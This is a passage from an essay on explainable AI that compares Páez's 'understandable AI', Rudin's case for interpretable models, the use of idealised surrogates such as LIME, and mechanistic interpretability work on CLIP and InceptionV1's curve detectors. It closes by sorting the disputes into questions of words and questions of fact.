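Páez proposes dropping the word "explanation" and aiming for "understandable AI", instead of looking for the right definition of explanation. The proposal treats understanding as an ability, so people understand a system if they can say what would have happened in other circumstances, or can use, repair or improve it. A loan officer who understands the loan network should be able to predict its decision on a new applicant and tell a refused applicant what to change.

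The advantage of this proposal is that researchers can test it. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, who asked participants to identify the factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Examples of how a different input would have changed the advice helped with neither task. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. In another experiment, salience maps helped people very little in predicting an image network's outputs. Such tests are uncommon, though. Of 117 papers that evaluated explanations of how a different input would have changed the output, only 36 included a study with users.

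Páez and Erasmus et al. disagree more about vocabulary than about goals. Both want methods that help people understand networks better, and both accept that this depends on who the people are. But they differ on whether an explanation has to be true. Erasmus et al. say that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, but they also define an interpretation as a new explanation and count approximations of a network as interpretations. An approximation is wrong about some inputs, so it is unclear how it can meet their standard. Páez avoids this problem by requiring only that an approximation be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

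### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

Rudin thinks a "true enough" explanation is inadequate when a decision could send somebody to prison. She argues that a post-hoc explanation is either wrong about some inputs or so accurate that it makes the black box redundant. A surrogate that matches the original model 90 per cent of the time gives a wrong account of the other 10 per cent, and a defendant cannot tell which group they are in.

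The loan network illustrates the second half of the dilemma. The two-rule policy matches the network's decision on every applicant, so a lender could delete the network and use the rules. But the argument works only for explanations of the whole model. LIME's formula for the refused applicant, 2·income − 3·debt + 0.5, gives the network's exact score wherever debt is above 0.5 and income exceeds debt. It gives wrong scores elsewhere, so it could not replace the network. A local explanation can therefore be accurate about one decision without making the black box redundant.

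Rudin's example of the surrogate based on race makes her case stronger than the dilemma alone does, because a surrogate could match every output and still give a false reason for those outputs.

#### Accuracy on different kinds of data

Rudin recommends interpretable models and argues that they are often not much less accurate than uninterpretable ones, at least for data in which each feature has a clear meaning. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from a person's age, sex and number of previous offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses far more factors.

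The table compares this result with a medical example and with findings from the section on networks designed to be interpretable.

| Data | More readable model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | List of three rules | COMPAS | About equally accurate |
| Medical records | List of rules for predicting strokes | Support vector machines and random forests | Comparable with the first, and not substantially worse than the second |
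| Photographs in 1,000 categories | Network with about five features per category | Ordinary network | Typical probability given to the right category falls from 38 to 26 per cent |
| Computer code | Network with nearly all weights set to zero | Ordinary network | Needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for similar ability |

The stroke result comes from Letham and colleagues, whom Páez cites. Support vector machines and random forests are models that people usually find hard to read. Páez presents the list as an example of a surrogate, but Letham and colleagues trained it on patients' data to make predictions itself, so it is evidence for Rudin's approach of replacing the black box.

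Räz remarks that deep networks may suit images and similar data, while random forests and boosted trees may suit tables in which each column has an intuitive meaning. This agrees with the pattern above, but it doesn't show that readable models are best for tables, because these models combine many decision trees and can be as hard to follow as a network.

So Rudin's advice is strongest for decisions about credit, bail and many medical risks, where the data usually come in tables, and much weaker for reading mammograms or writing text. Even for tables, two examples are not enough to show that a short list of rules will always do as well, so a lender would have to compare models on its own data.

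### False models that give understanding

Many scientific models are false in known ways but still help people understand the world. Kästner and Crook cite the philosopher Fleisher on this use of idealisation. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract each other, which is not true of any real gas. Students who learn the law still come to understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure, and they would gain little from a more accurate equation that was harder to use. This provides a reply to Rudin, because false models of networks might also help people understand them.

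A deliberate falsehood can make a model simple enough to use. It can also mark something as unimportant, as the ideal gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. And it can remove real influences so that people can see a particular pattern. For example, biologists have used a model of repeated exchanges in an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the simplified model makes it easier to see how a bat benefits from sharing when others return the favour.

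LIME similarly replaces a network's complicated function with a weighted sum and gives no weight to most parts of an image. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a network was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The weighted sum was a false description of the network's calculations, but it showed what was wrong with the network.

This is a good answer to the claim that an imperfect explanation cannot provide understanding, but it does not show that any particular surrogate provides it. Physicists know when the gas law fails, for instance at very high pressures, and can switch to another equation. People who read a surrogate often do not know when it fails. For example, heavily indebted applicants cannot tell from the single rule for loans that it may be wrong about them.

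An idealised explanation can therefore be good enough for a developer looking for faults, who can check a suspicion by testing the network further. A refused applicant usually can't run such tests and may have only one explanation to rely on.

### Mechanistic explanation

Kästner and Crook think that methods such as LIME, applied one case at a time, will never explain how a network works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A salience map could highlight the label, but it would not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal units found some that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knew about these units could have predicted the mistake.

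They recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a process down into smaller functions, find the parts that carry out each one, and then try to put the process back together. Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of units that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image network. Researchers led by Chris Olah went through several steps:

1. They generated images that strongly activated each unit in the early layers, and sorted the units into families, such as detectors for lines and curves.
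2. They followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors to see which earlier units contributed to them.
3. They tested the curve detectors on photographs and artificial images, to check that they responded to curves in general and not to particular curved objects.
4. They set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their account of the original, and found that it responded in much the same way.

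The curve detectors involve about 50,000 parameters in five layers, but a few sentences are enough to describe how they work. Early units detect simple patterns of light and dark, later ones combine these into lines and short curves, and the last ones combine those into longer curves.

Erasmus and colleagues would say that a mechanist explanation of InceptionV1 existed before any of this research, with all its units as the parts. Kästner and Crook have a stricter requirement, that the parts have a function people can identify. Nobody knew the function of the curve detectors until somebody looked for it. Because people can fail to find an explanation of this kind, the claim that a network has one is informative about that network.

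Kästner and Crook answer several objections. Large models have too many parameters to inspect one by one, but researchers do not have to because the same patterns recur. People may lack words for what some parts do, but scientists often invent new concepts. Neuroscientists have not fully explained the brain after decades of study, but they cannot read every connection or repeat an experiment exactly, as researchers can with a network. The work is expensive, but findings about one model may carry over to others.

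These are reasons to try to explain an ordinary network, and the curve detectors are an encouraging result. But curves are a favourable case, because people already had a word for them and the relevant layers are close to the input image. The results for language models described earlier cover only a small part of what those models do.

#### Whether the explanation is already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the steps by which a network turns inputs into outputs are an implicit explanation of its behaviour, so researchers can judge an explanation by how well it matches those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement on outputs, which is also called fidelity. "Explanatory faithfulness" also requires the explanation's intermediate results to match the network's,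 layer by layer.

In the loan network, the two-rule policy gives every decision correctly but never calculates h1 or h2, so it is faithful only to the behaviour. An explanation is faithful in both senses if it works out how far income exceeds debt and how much debt lies above 0.5, then combines the two results. A loan officer might still prefer the two rules because they are quicker to use. Explanatory faithfulness matters more to somebody who wants to change the network or predict what will happen if part of it fails.

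A printout of the weights is perfectly faithful in both senses, so faithfulness cannot be the only aim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress what the network does into a form people can understand. Whether such explanations exist depends on what networks learn. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that work well on new data, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They consider mechanistic interpretability hopeless if the conjecture is false, and they acknowledge that some networks may have memorised answers or learned unreliable shortcuts.

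Matching a network's steps also doesn't settle what the steps mean. Méloux and colleagues found many valid interpretations of a single circuit, so there may be more than one good account of what a network is doing with its numbers, even though the numbers are known.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

A dispute is about words if both sides would expect the same result from every experiment on a network and its users. The argument over the indefeasibility thesis is mostly about words by this test, since nobody involved expects a doctor to learn anything from 11 million weights. Several of the other disagreements depend on facts that researchers can investigate.

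| Question | Words or facts? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a list of all the weights an explanation? | Words | Agreeing on a definition |
| Are weights laws, and are a network's steps causes? | Mostly words | Agreeing on definitions, except where hardware fails |
| Can people know a network's weights? | Facts | Access to the file; the answer is yes for public models |
| Are interpretable models as accurate as networks? | Facts | Comparing them on each task |
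| Do surrogates help people understand a network? | Facts, once people agree on a test | Checking what people can predict or correct with the surrogate |
| Can people understand the algorithms that large networks learn? | Facts | Finding and testing those algorithms; still open |

The dispute over what "explainable" means would matter if, for example, a law required lenders to use "explainable" models. In Erasmus and colleagues' sense of the word, any network would comply as long as the lender had its weights. In Gilpin and colleagues' sense, the lender would also need an account of the network that people could understand and question. Because a refused applicant would be entitled to very different things in each case, the law would have to state what the applicant must be able to do with the explanation.
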